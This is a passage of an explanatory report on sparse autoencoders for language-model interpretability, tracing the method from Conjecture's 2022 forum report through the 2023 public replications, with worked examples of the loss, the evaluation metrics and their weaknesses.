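# Sparse autoencoders for interpretability: from forum reports to conference papers

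## What a sparse autoencoder does and where the research appears

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one. Each internal state is a long list of numbers. The SAE approximates each state as a sum of a few directions from a fixed set, which usually contains many more directions than the state has numbers. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, such as Arabic script or legal terminology. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network computes by analyzing its internal workings.

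The method reached language models through a web forum, where three researchers posted an unfinished report in December 2022. Volunteers repeated and extended the work in public during 2023. That autumn, the method appeared in a preprint (a paper released before peer review) and in a long article on a website of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, within three weeks of each other. The preprint later became a paper at a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers have disagreed ever since about how much the method finds and what evidence would show that it finds anything.

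### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and SAE researchers mostly work with transformer activations from two places, the residual stream and the MLP layers. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. The MLP layer is the part of a transformer layer that consists of ordinary neurons, each of which passes its input through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a set of case studies of single neurons, uses the word "neuron" only for these MLP units, not for the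 coordinates of the residual stream.

Studying a network neuron by neuron works for some neurons, such as units in image classifiers that respond to curves and little else. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give the example of a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* traces the observation to earlier work on vision networks, including a 2013 study in which Szegedy and colleagues found single neurons no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists polysemanticity as a pervasive challenge in the strongest models.

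In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the explanation that prompted the work on SAEs. They start from the idea that a network represents a feature, meaning roughly a concept or property of the input, as a direction in activation space. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each scaled by the feature's strength. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for many more that are nearly at right angles. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use such directions to store more features than they have dimensions. This causes some interference, so when one feature is active, others seem to be slightly active too. A neuron is one axis of the space, and under this hypothesis many feature directions have a component along it.

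There is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions. The one they had in mind as they wrote defines a feature as something that a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to, though they said they were not very attached to it.

Their evidence came from very small networks trained on synthetic data, so the experimenters knew the features because they had made them. In one experiment the input had 20 features. Each was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the 20 numbers into five dimensions and then reconstructed them, and the loss gave some features more weight than others. A linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at its output did the same when the features were dense (almost always active). As the experimenters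 raised S, making the features sparser, this network began to store more than five. At first it arranged some of them in opposite pairs, then in more complicated shapes.

The loss function explains this. It is a sum of terms for inputs with no active features, one, two, and so on, each weighted by how often such inputs occur. As S approaches 1, the terms for zero and one active feature dominate. When only one feature is active, its negative overlap with other directions adds nothing to the loss, because the ReLU turns the negative values into zeros. Interference then increases the loss mainly when features are active together, which is rare when they are sparse.

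Superposition and polysemanticity are easy to confuse. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* points out that one can establish polysemanticity by studying a single neuron, but to establish superposition one must show that the whole space represents more features than it has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues also showed that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose four mutually exclusive features, A to D, are equally common and each predicts a different next token. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off. If it fires only on A, the network predicts A perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training for lower loss therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. This is one reason Bricken and colleagues stopped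 trying to build language models whose neurons each represent one feature, and instead decomposed the activations of models that were already trained.

In the discussion section of *Toy Models of Superposition*, the researchers expected superposition, and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, to carry over from toy models to real networks. They were much less certain that their results about geometry and the course of training would.

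### The equations

If activations are sparse sums of feature directions, it should be possible to work backwards from a large collection of activations to the directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, identify this with sparse dictionary learning, a problem that Olshausen and Field had described in 1997. An SAE is a cheap approximate method for it. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, with x for the activation, it computes

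h = ReLU(W_E(x − b_D) + b_E)

x' = W_D h + b_D

and training adjusts the two matrices and the two bias vectors to reduce, on average over many activations,

loss = ‖x − x'‖² + λ(h_1 + h_2 + … + h_m).

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed vector b_D, takes the dot product of the result with each row of W_E, adds a bias and sets negative values to zero. The result is the code h, a list of m numbers, one for each latent. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the columns of W_D, weighted by h, and then adds b_D back. Those columns are the dictionary. Normally m is larger than the number of dimensions in x, because the aim is to find more directions than the space has axes.

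The squared error in the loss rewards accurate reconstruction. The other term, the L1 penalty, is proportional to the sum of the latents' activations, and the researcher chooses its weight, λ. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but a count changes in jumps, and the usual training methods need a slope. The sum has a slope, but penalizing it also pushes every active latent somewhat below its proper value, which researchers call shrinkage. Both groups also fix the length of the dictionary directions. Otherwise, as Cunningham and colleagues explain, training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the latents smaller, without increasing sparsity.

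This procedure uses no labels, and the loss does not depend on how the language model later uses the activation. Bricken and colleagues used this second fact to test their interpretations of latents. If changing a latent alters the model's output in the way its apparent meaning suggests, that is independent evidence for the interpretation, because the autoencoder was not trained to produce the agreement.

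Both groups call the SAE's units "features", the same word they use for the concepts that the model supposedly represents. This report calls the units "latents", because whether a given latent matches a feature is an empirical question, and using one word for both makes it easy to assume that they match.

### Three directions in a plane

A small example shows what sparsity contributes. Activations have two coordinates, and the dictionary holds three directions of length 1, set 120 degrees apart: d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.866) and d3 = (−0.5, −0.866). Elhage and colleagues describe this equilateral triangle as the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions. The dot product of any two directions is −0.5. Both biases are zero and the weights are tied, so the encoder's rows are the same three directions as the decoder's columns.

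| Input x | Before the ReLU | Code h | Reconstruction x' | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2d2 | (−1, 2, −1) | (0, 2, 0) | 2d2 | 0 |
| d1 + d2 | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5d1 + 0.5d2 | 0.25 |
| d1 + d2 + d3 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 2 is present, at strength 2, its overlap with the other directions is negative, so the ReLU sets their readings to zero and the copy is exact. When features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, each lowers the other's reading by half a unit, so the code and the copy both come out at half strength. In the last row, the three directions cancel, so a token with all three features has the same activation as a token with none. The squared error is zero even though the code has lost all three features.

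This does more harm the more often features coincide. If each of the three is present on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, then about 1% of the tokens with at least one feature have more than one. If each is present on half of all tokens, the share is 57%.

The L1 penalty also removes an ambiguity in the code. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every latent leaves the copy unchanged. For example, (1, 3, 1) and (0, 2, 0) both rebuild 2d2 exactly, so their squared error is zero. The penalty favors (0, 2, 0) because it is 2λ for that code and 5λ for (1, 3, 1).

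The error on d1 + d2 comes from the encoder, since the dictionary can rebuild that input exactly from the code (1, 1, 0). An algorithm that searched for the sparsest exact code would find it, but an SAE computes its code in a single pass, without searching. Untying the weights helps somewhat. Turning the encoder's first row by 30 degrees puts it at right angles to d2, and turning the second row likewise puts it at right angles to d1. With both rows also lengthened by about 15%, the SAE reproduces each feature on its own and the pair d1 + d2 exactly, but its squared error on either of the other two pairs rises from 0.25 to 0.75. The change lowers the average squared error if the pair of features 1 and 2 occurs more than twice as often as the other two pairs together.

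The two 2023 groups differed on whether to tie the encoder and decoder weights. Cunningham and colleagues tied them because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the direction that represents it, and because tying halved the memory they needed. They saw no loss of performance on the residual stream but some on MLP activations. Bricken and colleagues, who worked on MLP activations, left the weights untied. They found that where several dictionary directions lay close together, training had tilted the matching encoder rows further apart, which reduced confusion between the features.

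Bricken and colleagues tried several classic search methods but preferred the SAE, even though its encoder misses answers that its own dictionary contains. They gave two reasons. First, an SAE copes with very large datasets; they trained theirs on 8 billion activations. Second, a search method may be too strong. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for recovering a sparse code exactly in the general case, so a language model is surely not doing this when it predicts a word. A powerful method could therefore extract features that the model itself cannot access, while an SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer and should have similar limits. This second argument is plausible, but it is based on the similarity between the architectures rather than on a measurement.

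### L0 and loss recovered

Researchers report two numbers for almost every SAE. One is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. The first two inputs in the table have one and two active latents, so the L0 over those two inputs is 1.5.

Loss recovered concerns the language model's own performance. Researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's copies, and measure how much worse it becomes at predicting the next token. For a scale they use the damage from setting the same activations to zero. Suppose the untouched model has a loss of 3.0, the model with zeroed activations a loss of 8.0, and the model with the SAE's copies a loss of 3.5. Zeroing costs 5.0 and the SAE wins back 4.5 of that:

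loss recovered = (8.0 − 3.5) / (8.0 − 3.0) = 0.9, or 90%.

The figure depends heavily on the baseline. Zeroing a layer can be exceptionally destructive to a model, so Bricken and colleagues treat percentages of this kind as overestimates. If a gentler way of disabling the layer gave a loss of 5.0 instead of 8.0, the same SAE, still adding 0.5 to the loss, would score 75%.

A lower λ usually improves the copy but lets more latents fire, so loss recovered and L0 rise together, and a high percentage of loss recovered means little without the L0. Neither number measures whether a latent corresponds to anything a person would recognise. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure that did, including one from information theory, but found none satisfactory. They instead used a combination of manual inspection of examples, how often latents fired, reconstruction error, and tests on toy data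 with known features.

### Where the work appears

Claims about SAEs were published in outlets that differ widely in how they check claims. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe how a mechanistic interpretability community formed separately from the older community that studied language models within natural language processing. Much of the early SAE work came from the newer community, which often published outside journals and conferences.

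LessWrong is a public discussion site with a strong interest in AI alignment. The AI Alignment Forum is a smaller site that shares most of its software and many of its posts. It opened in 2018 and held about two thousand posts by its third year, according to its *Welcome & FAQ!*. Some 50 to 100 members can post there directly. For everyone else, moderators accept or reject each post within three days and give at least a sentence of explanation if they reject it, according to *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members*. Whatever they decide, the post remains on LessWrong, where anyone can read and discuss it and its author can continue editing it. Researchers can post anything they might mention to a colleague in the lab or at a workshop, including unfinished work. Posts are not refereed, and although criticism can arrive within hours, it depends on who takes an interest.

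Anthropic's interpretability team publishes on its own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The researchers explain there that they would previously have submitted their work to Distill, a refereed online journal for interactive articles. Distill began an open-ended pause in 2021 after its volunteer editors had struggled with burnout, and it reminded authors that they could publish for themselves. The team's website carries short notes as well as long papers such as *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team asked readers to treat such notes like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team invited several outside researchers to comment and published their comments with the article. This is more scrutiny than a company blog usually gets, but less than peer review, because the team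 chose the commentators and none of them could reject the paper.

The main conferences for this research are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They are as important in machine learning as journals are in most sciences. Several referees read each paper, the authors reply, and the organisers reject most submissions. ICLR posts its reviews on a public site, OpenReview, so outsiders can see what the referees objected to. However, referees rarely rerun an experiment, and acceptance mainly means that a few specialists found the comparisons adequate. The process takes months, and authors commonly release a preprint well before it ends, so a paper's conference date can fall in the year after its results became public.

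## The interim report of December 2022

In mid-December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Conjecture, an AI safety company, had started that March with three founders and five early employees, according to its November retrospective (Conjecture, 2022).

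*Toy Models of Superposition* had prompted the three researchers to look for a method that could find more features than a space has dimensions, which many of the best-known methods cannot do. They first tested the SAE on artificial activations, because they would know the true features.

### Planting the features

They began by drawing 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as the planted features. For each artificial activation, they added together five of these features on average, each multiplied by a random strength between 0 and 1.

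The researchers wanted some features to be common and others rare, and some to appear together, so they gave each feature its own probability of appearing. They sampled from a 512-dimensional normal distribution with correlated coordinates and converted each coordinate into a number between 0 and 1 using the cumulative normal curve. They made these numbers decay exponentially from the first feature to the last, then rescaled them so that the probabilities added up to five. For each activation, they used a separate random draw with each feature's probability to determine whether that feature was present.

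This procedure produces less correlation than it seems to. A reader commented under the post that it correlates the probabilities, but the coin tosses remain independent, so once the probabilities are known, the presence of one feature doesn't help predict whether another is present. The authors agreed, and added that features in language models almost certainly tend to appear together. The omission matters because an SAE can lower its L1 penalty by merging features that usually coincide, and the toy data gave it little incentive to make this mistake. If two features at right angles are both present at strength 1, two separate latents have a total activation of 2, while one latent pointing halfway between them needs only 1.41.

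### Training the autoencoder

The SAE was close to the one in the equations above, with separate encoder and decoder weights, dictionary directions of length 1, and no bias in the decoder. The loss was the same, except that the researchers divided the squared error by the number of dimensions and the L1 penalty by the number of latents.

The researchers trained the SAE with Adam, a standard optimizer, on batches of 256 activations. They gave it 512 latents, the same as the number of planted features, except when they were studying the effect of dictionary size.

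This loss does not reward the SAE for finding the planted directions. The SAE could in principle copy its inputs well using quite different directions, and the authors had thought this might happen. In an extreme case, the dictionary could consist of the 256 coordinate axes and their 256 opposites. The encoder would pass each positive coordinate to one latent and each negative coordinate, with its sign reversed, to another, and the decoder would put them back. The copy would be perfect even though the dictionary contained no information about the data.

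The L1 penalty discourages this solution, which uses about 256 latents for every activation, with values that add up to roughly 16. The true code uses about five latents, with values that add up to 2.5. To the authors' "slight surprise", the penalty was enough in practice, and the trained decoder came close to the planted features. They noted some theoretical support for this result in a textbook by Wright and Ma, which proves that minimizing an L1 penalty can recover the true components of sparse data.

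### Mean max cosine similarity

To score recovery, the Conjecture researchers used mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For G planted features F_1 to F_G and dictionary directions D_1 to D_m,

MMCS = (1/G) Σ_g max_j cos(F_g, D_j).

The score is the average similarity between each planted feature and the dictionary direction closest to it. Each feature has to be matched to its closest direction because an SAE can learn the right directions in any order.

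Suppose there are two planted features, F_1 = (1, 0) and F_2 = (0, 1), and the SAE has learned D_1 = (0.8, 0.6) and D_2 = (0, 1).

| | D_1 | D_2 | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| F_1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| F_2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The MMCS is (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9. Adding a third direction to the dictionary, even a meaningless one, could never lower this score, because the maximum counts only the best match. The authors acknowledged a related weakness, which is that the measure ignores redundant copies of the same feature. It also gives substantial credit to merged features. A dictionary with the single direction (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two features, still scores 0.71.

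The score therefore needs reference points. In 256 dimensions, a dictionary of 512 random directions would score about 0.19, and so would the useless dictionary of axes and their opposites. Higher scores can also be misleading. Pierre Peigné, whom Sharkey supervised in a training program for alignment researchers, tried filling the dictionary with raw data points before training. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly* (2023), he reported that this gave a starting MMCS of about 0.65, compared with less than 0.3 for the usual starting point. His data had 128 dimensions, so the figures do not apply exactly to 256. But raw data points are mixtures of the features that the SAE is supposed to separate, so a dictionary can score 0.65 without having separated any of them. Only scores near 1 are good evidence that the SAE has recovered the features.

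### Results on the toy data

The SAE recovered the planted features almost completely over a wide range of L1 penalty weights, from about 0.03 to 0.3. Below that range, it still reconstructed its inputs accurately but learned the wrong directions, so a low reconstruction error did not mean that it had recovered the features. Above that range, too few latents were active.

Dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as there were planted features all found nearly all of the features, and MMCS fell only slowly as the dictionary grew. This was encouraging for work on real models, where nobody knows how many features to look for, because a researcher could choose a large dictionary and accept the extra computation. Larger dictionaries needed a larger λ, but the loss divides the penalty by the number of latents, which would produce this effect by itself. Sharkey later called this division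 a mistake.

The authors also tried autoencoders that learn to remove noise added to their inputs. These also recovered the features, with a slightly lower MMCS, but the amount of noise had to be tuned more precisely than the L1 penalty.

### Three checks for when the truth is unknown

A real model has no planted features, so MMCS with the true features cannot be computed. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which introduces large artificial data sets for testing SAEs, still calls the lack of known true features a key challenge. The Conjecture researchers proposed three indirect checks and used the toy data to test whether each one pointed to the right settings.

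The first was to count dead latents, which no longer activate on any input. In the toy experiments, a latent counted as dead if it had not activated for 500 batches. Dead latents almost never appeared while the dictionary was no larger than the number of planted features, but they did appear once the dictionary was too big or the penalty too high. A researcher could therefore enlarge the dictionary until dead latents appeared, and use that size to estimate the number of features. This worked well on the toy data. The largest dictionary without dead latents, at the highest penalty that produced none, had exactly 512 latents and a λ of 0.177, inside the range where recovery was best.

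The second check used plateaus in the loss, which the authors called "loss stickiness". As they raised λ, the reconstruction error stayed roughly level and then jumped. The penalty term also had a plateau, then dropped to zero because no latent was firing. MMCS was high where the two plateaus overlapped. If the dictionary was too small, there was no overlap, since any increase in sparsity made the reconstruction worse. To show both effects in one plot, the authors took the logarithm of each term, put the two on a common scale and added them. The right penalty was visible in the plot, but the right dictionary size was harder to see. When a commenter asked what was wrong with looking at each term separately, the authors agreed that doing so was probably better.

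For the third check, the researchers trained dictionaries of different sizes and compared them with one another, using the smaller dictionary in place of the planted features in the MMCS formula. They reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. If two dictionaries have the right size, each should learn the true features, so they should agree. If the smaller one is too small, it must combine features or leave some out, and agreement should fall. If only the larger one is too large, its surplus latents will be dead or redundant, and they will not lower agreement because the formula takes a maximum. If both are too large, the surplus latents in the smaller dictionary will have no good match, and agreement should fall a little. Agreement should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary has the right size.

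The interim report stated that, on the toy data, agreement between a dictionary and larger ones peaked when the dictionary was the right size. A reader who later worked through the plot was less sure, and thought the peak was at half the right size. He suggested that a small dictionary learns the most common features separately instead of blending them. Larger dictionaries would then contain every direction in the smaller one and agree well with it, even though it had missed half the features.

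The assumption behind the check has a more general weakness, which is that two SAEs trained with the same loss on the same kind of data can make the same mistakes. If the loss favors merging two features that usually occur together, both SAEs may merge them and so agree on a wrong answer. The check also assumes that there is one correct set of features. This is true by construction for planted features, but it is an open question for a language model. Researchers later tested directly how closely dictionaries trained on real models agree.

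### The small language model

The researchers then trained a six-layer transformer language model with 31 million parameters on text from Wikipedia. Its residual stream had 256 dimensions, and its MLP layers had 1,024 neurons each. They trained SAEs with up to 102,400 latents on the MLP activations and repeated the three checks. If the toy data resembled real activations, the plots should have looked alike. The results below are for the model's second layer, which the researchers considered roughly representative of the others.

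| Check | Toy data | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | Appear once the dictionary exceeds the number of planted features | None, even with 102,400 latents |
| Plateaus in the loss | Clear, with a peak at the best penalty | A sharp drop near 1,024 latents and a flat region near 32,000, but no clear peak |
| Agreement between dictionaries | High near the right settings | Never above about 0.4 |

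The three checks did not point to the same dictionary size, and the authors concluded that they could not tell whether they had found the model's features. The low agreement was the most troubling result. It was above the simplest estimate of chance, since random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions would agree at only about 0.14, even with 102,400 candidates. But real activations do not fill their space evenly, which makes chance agreement more likely, and Peigné's starting dictionaries show that a score can be high before an SAE has separated anything.

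The authors listed possible explanations for the mismatch. The dictionaries might have been too small, or training might have stopped too early. Real activations might contain noise that no dictionary can explain, or features that occupy a range of directions rather than one. The toy data might also have been unrealistic. For example, its features pointed in all directions, while MLP activations are mostly positive, and it had only two features per dimension. Charlie Steiner and other readers thought this ratio was too favorable, since a higher one would cause much more interference, and the authors agreed that this probably explained a lot of the mismatch.

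Another commenter proposed training SAEs on data that clearly do not contain many features, such as random points in a square, to see whether the method finds some anyway. The authors said they would be curious to see the results. Their own experiments had shown that an SAE can find features that exist, but gave no comparable evidence about what it does when there are none. This gap became much more important once researchers began to judge SAEs by how sensible their latents looked.

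### The April 2023 update

Conjecture's researchers returned to the problem in January and February 2023, and on 30 April they posted ten slides. In *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge made the language model much smaller and the toy data harder. The new model still had six layers, but its residual stream had only 16 dimensions and its MLP layers had 64 neurons. The toy data again had 512 planted features, now eight per dimension, and their frequencies followed a power law instead of an exponential decay.

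This time the plots for the two kinds of data looked much more similar. The researchers suspected that the SAEs in the interim report had been severely undertrained. This is plausible, because the interim experiments had used about 15 million activations per layer, while Bricken and colleagues later used 8 billion for a model with a single layer. Undertraining would also explain why no latents had died, since a latent that has not settled may keep firing occasionally, and two dictionaries that have not finished training would be unlikely to match. However, the researchers had changed the size of the model and the toy data at the same time, so the closer match between the plots does not show that more training caused the improvement.

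Very tentatively, they estimated that the layer they studied held between 512 and 1,024 features, of which about 600 were easy to label. To find out what the latents responded to, they looked at the passages that activated each one most strongly. Their slides give labels for a random sample of 31 latents. Some labels are quite specific, such as Greek letters, commas after numbers, the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and the 9 in dates that begin with 19. But they marked six of the 31 latents as polysemantic or possibly so, including one that responded both to equations and to words about the brain. They thought another might be broken or dead. Several more have labels that join things with no obvious connection, such as the word "parking" and the token "Im", or "rational" and the concept of a terrorist.

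Around 19 of the 31 latents, or about 60%, had a single recognizable subject. That is a respectable result for so small a model, but the people who labeled the latents had trained the SAE and hoped it would work, and they did not label neurons or random directions for comparison. Sharkey and colleagues planned to show that the latents were more monosemantic than either, to automate the labeling, and to edit the model by silencing or swapping individual features.

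### Publishing early

Conjecture then had a policy of publishing quick results, and the authors presented the interim report as preliminary and incomplete. They wanted other researchers to know as soon as possible that no elaborate sparse coding method was needed, at least on toy data, and they wanted criticism while they could still use it. They got a good deal of it in the comments on the post, including the objections about correlation and about the number of features per dimension.

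They did not release their code, saying that preparing it would have added to the work of publishing interim results, but they promised to include it in any final report. No final report had appeared by June 2023, when volunteers published a replication of the toy experiments with open code. In *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, the volunteers said they wrote their own code because the original was proprietary. Both reasons may be true, since all three authors had left Conjecture by then and could no longer share code that belonged to the company. Sharkey answered the volunteers' questions, and Peigné gave them some of the code for generating data.

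Sharkey defended the policy in a comment he added to the post after two papers came out in autumn 2023. One was by Cunningham and colleagues, whose project he had supervised, and the other was by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. He said the policy had drawn criticism he thought undue, and that its benefits could take a long time to show. He cited the two papers as evidence that a rough early report had let two teams explore different directions at once, and estimated that the post had saved the field some time. The Anthropic paper is the weaker example, because a researcher there had commented under the original post that the company was already working on something very similar.

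### The figure of 100,000 features

Sharkey's comment also contained regrets. He found the language-model results underwhelming, and he was sorry to have published a specific number of features.

The number came from the first check. On the toy data, latents began to die when the dictionary grew larger than the number of features. On the language model, none had died even in the largest dictionary, which had 102,400 latents. If the same pattern held, the model had more than 102,400 features, or over 400 for every dimension of its residual stream. The authors called this evidence "very weak, tentative" and suggested that noise in the data might have kept the latents alive.

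Even so, they concluded that if the ratio was right, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training the models. This made them more interested in the alternative Anthropic had discussed, building models without superposition.

The estimate assumed that a rule from the toy data also held for a model on which the other two checks had behaved differently than they did on the toy data. It also assumed that the SAEs had finished training, which the authors came to doubt within a few months. They later estimated that the smaller model had 512 to 1,024 features, or 32 to 64 per dimension of the residual stream, far below the earlier figure of 400. The two models are too different for the lower ratio to refute the higher one, but it shows how little one could rely on the first estimate.

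The figure continued to circulate after the update. In September 2023, five months later, Peigné quoted the passage in the discussion under *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly* to explain why he worried about the cost of applying SAEs to large models. He repeated the authors' warning about their low confidence and asked whether he had missed newer evidence. Sharkey had the impression that many other readers had made too much of the number despite its qualifications. He thought he could have avoided the misunderstanding by leaving the number out, or by not publishing the language-model results at all.

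## Public replications in the summer of 2023

Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs published their replication in June 2023. They reported that they had reproduced Conjecture's toy results, and set three of their plots beside the originals to compare MMCS with the planted features, dead latents and agreement between dictionaries. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had also replicated the results, so there was little doubt that an SAE could recover planted features. Nobody had yet shown that one found comparable features in a language model of ordinary design. Cunningham and Riggs worked on that question for the next two months, with help from Robert Huben, Aidan Ewart and Sharkey.

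The project had a public channel on the Discord server of EleutherAI, a research group that releases open language models, and the volunteers invited anyone interested to join. EleutherAI also supplied computing power.

### A division in the loss

About two weeks after the first post, Cunningham reported that the group had repeated Conjecture's April experiments on a small transformer. He had trained it with nanoGPT, a compact training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The model had six layers, a residual stream of 32 dimensions and MLP layers of 128 neurons. Training took about nine hours on four consumer graphics cards. The model predicted English text poorly, with a loss of 5.13, which is equivalent to choosing each token from about 170 equally likely options.

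While comparing SAEs of different sizes on this model, the volunteers found the cause of an odd pattern in Conjecture's plots. In a grid of λ against dictionary size, the settings that worked well lay along diagonals. Huben showed that each diagonal corresponded to a constant ratio between the two. The reason was Conjecture's division of the L1 penalty by the number of latents, m, which made the loss

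squared error + (λ/m)(h_1 + h_2 + … + h_m).

On the toy data, the values in the correct code add up to about 2.5 whatever the dictionary size. The penalty on that code is therefore 2.5λ/512 with 512 latents and 2.5λ/4,096, an eighth as much, with 4,096 latents. To encourage sparsity equally in the larger dictionary, λ has to be eight times larger. When the volunteers stopped dividing by the number of latents, the diagonals became vertical lines, and a single λ worked for a wide range of dictionary sizes.

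Because the mistake only changed what a given λ meant, it affected comparisons between dictionaries but did not invalidate the results for any single one. Conjecture's agreement check matched each dictionary with larger ones trained at the same λ, which had in effect received a weaker penalty. A drop in agreement could therefore come from the difference in sparsity as well as the difference in size.

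### Two kinds of latent

MMCS is an average, and the volunteers learned more from the scores of individual latents when they compared one dictionary with a larger one. Few of these scores were near the average. Most were either near 1 or between about 0.25 and 0.4.

The lower group is what chance would produce. In 128 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is usually within 0.09 of zero. But each latent's score is the highest of many comparisons, and the highest among 4,096 random directions is typically about 0.3. Huben simulated random directions and found a peak in the same place.

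Dead latents are one likely source of these random-looking directions. A dead latent's activation is zero, so the ReLU passes no gradient to its encoder row, and its decoder column has no effect on the reconstruction. Training therefore leaves both at roughly the random direction they started with. Huben suggested in *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, posted on 22 June, that the high-scoring latents might be the model's real features and the low-scoring ones dead latents or products of noise. He marked both suggestions as speculative.

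A low average can also come from a mix of these two groups. Most latents in the 512-latent dictionary had a nearly identical partner in the larger dictionaries. Most in the 2,048-latent dictionary had none, which lowered the average, even though the number of close matches was higher. If 40% of latents score 1 and the rest score 0.3, the average is 0.58, although no latent has a score near that. Conjecture's agreement scores of 0.4 or less may have hidden a similar mixture.

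With more training, more latents had a match above 0.9. But the average rose so slowly that Cunningham could not tell whether longer training would ever make the dictionaries agree fully, as Conjecture had hoped.

He also checked whether the SAE had simply rediscovered single neurons. For each dictionary direction he calculated an effective number of neurons,

1 / (p_1² + p_2² + … + p_128²),

where p_i is neuron i's share of the direction's total weight, ignoring signs. The result is 1 for a direction along a single neuron and 128 for one that weights all neurons equally. Random directions averaged 82. The latents with close matches averaged 85 and the others 83, so with two exceptions the SAE had found directions spread across the whole layer. Cunningham had thought they might involve fewer neurons, because a network could then use each neuron's nonlinearity to screen out interference.

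### Six hundred latents in Pythia-70M

In July, Riggs moved to Pythia-70M, a language model from EleutherAI that other people used. It has 70 million parameters, and its MLP layers have 2,048 neurons each. In *tentatively found 600 monosemantic features in a small lm*, he trained two SAEs separately on one of these layers and treated a close match between their latents as a sign that a latent was real. He estimated that one SAE had learned more than 600 features and guessed that the layer held 8,000 to 16,000.

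Riggs examined latent number 52, which had a similarity of about 0.99 with its partner. The passages that activated it most contained dollar signs in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which a dollar sign opens and closes each formula. The latent fired on the opening sign but not the closing one. Because top examples can make a latent look cleaner than it is, he also sampled passages across its whole range of activation. Nearly all of them were LaTeX, but one was about a tariff of $100 billion. That passage activated the latent only weakly, at 0.14 compared with 5 for a strong example.

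The latent seemed to separate mathematical dollar signs from financial ones, and Riggs tested this by changing the text. Adding "sold" sharply reduced the latent's activation. He then placed every token in the model's vocabulary, one at a time, before the phrase "for all $". Only 97 lowered the activation, and those that lowered it most were related to money. When he subtracted the latent's direction from the model's activations, the predictions changed only for tokens related to LaTeX.

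Two other tests gave less support to the interpretation. Most of the tokens that activated the latent most strongly when presented alone did not fit it, although single tokens are unusual input for a language model. Riggs also tried to read the latent's meaning from the output tokens that its direction makes more likely, but got nothing sensible for this latent or for the ten with the highest similarity.

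Even so, this was much stronger evidence than Conjecture's labels, because Riggs made predictions that could have failed on new text. But it covered only one latent, which he had chosen because it did not correspond to a single neuron. He also looked at the 70 latents with the highest similarity, for about two minutes each. For most of the 600 latents, the similarity score was the only evidence.

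Riggs could not check most of the latents with low similarity because they had fired fewer than ten times in 500,000 tokens, and most of those had never fired. This fits the explanation that the lower peak consists largely of dead latents. But a few live latents with low similarity looked meaningful, including one that affected predictions only after the letters "rom", as in "Romberg". He found more examples after training more dictionaries on more data, so one SAE could learn a plausible feature that another had missed.

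### Scoring explanations automatically

Neither post included a systematic comparison with neurons. Conjecture had planned one, and an automated method for doing it had just appeared. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to write an explanation of each neuron in a version of GPT-2. They then measured how well a language model could predict each neuron's activations from its explanation.

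In June, Cunningham estimated that scoring would cost 20 cents per query, with hundreds of latents or neurons to score in each dictionary. The volunteers could not afford this, so Cunningham publicly asked for a few thousand dollars. OpenAI later gave the project GPT-4 credits. Cunningham did the work during the summer 2023 program of MATS, which trains AI alignment researchers, and MATS lists him as its fellow on the paper that followed.

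In July he published the results. His procedure for each latent was as follows.

1. Take a fragment of 64 tokens from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and record the latent's activation on every token.
2. Select the 20 fragments with the highest average activation. Show five of them to GPT-4, along with the activations, and ask it to explain when the latent fires.
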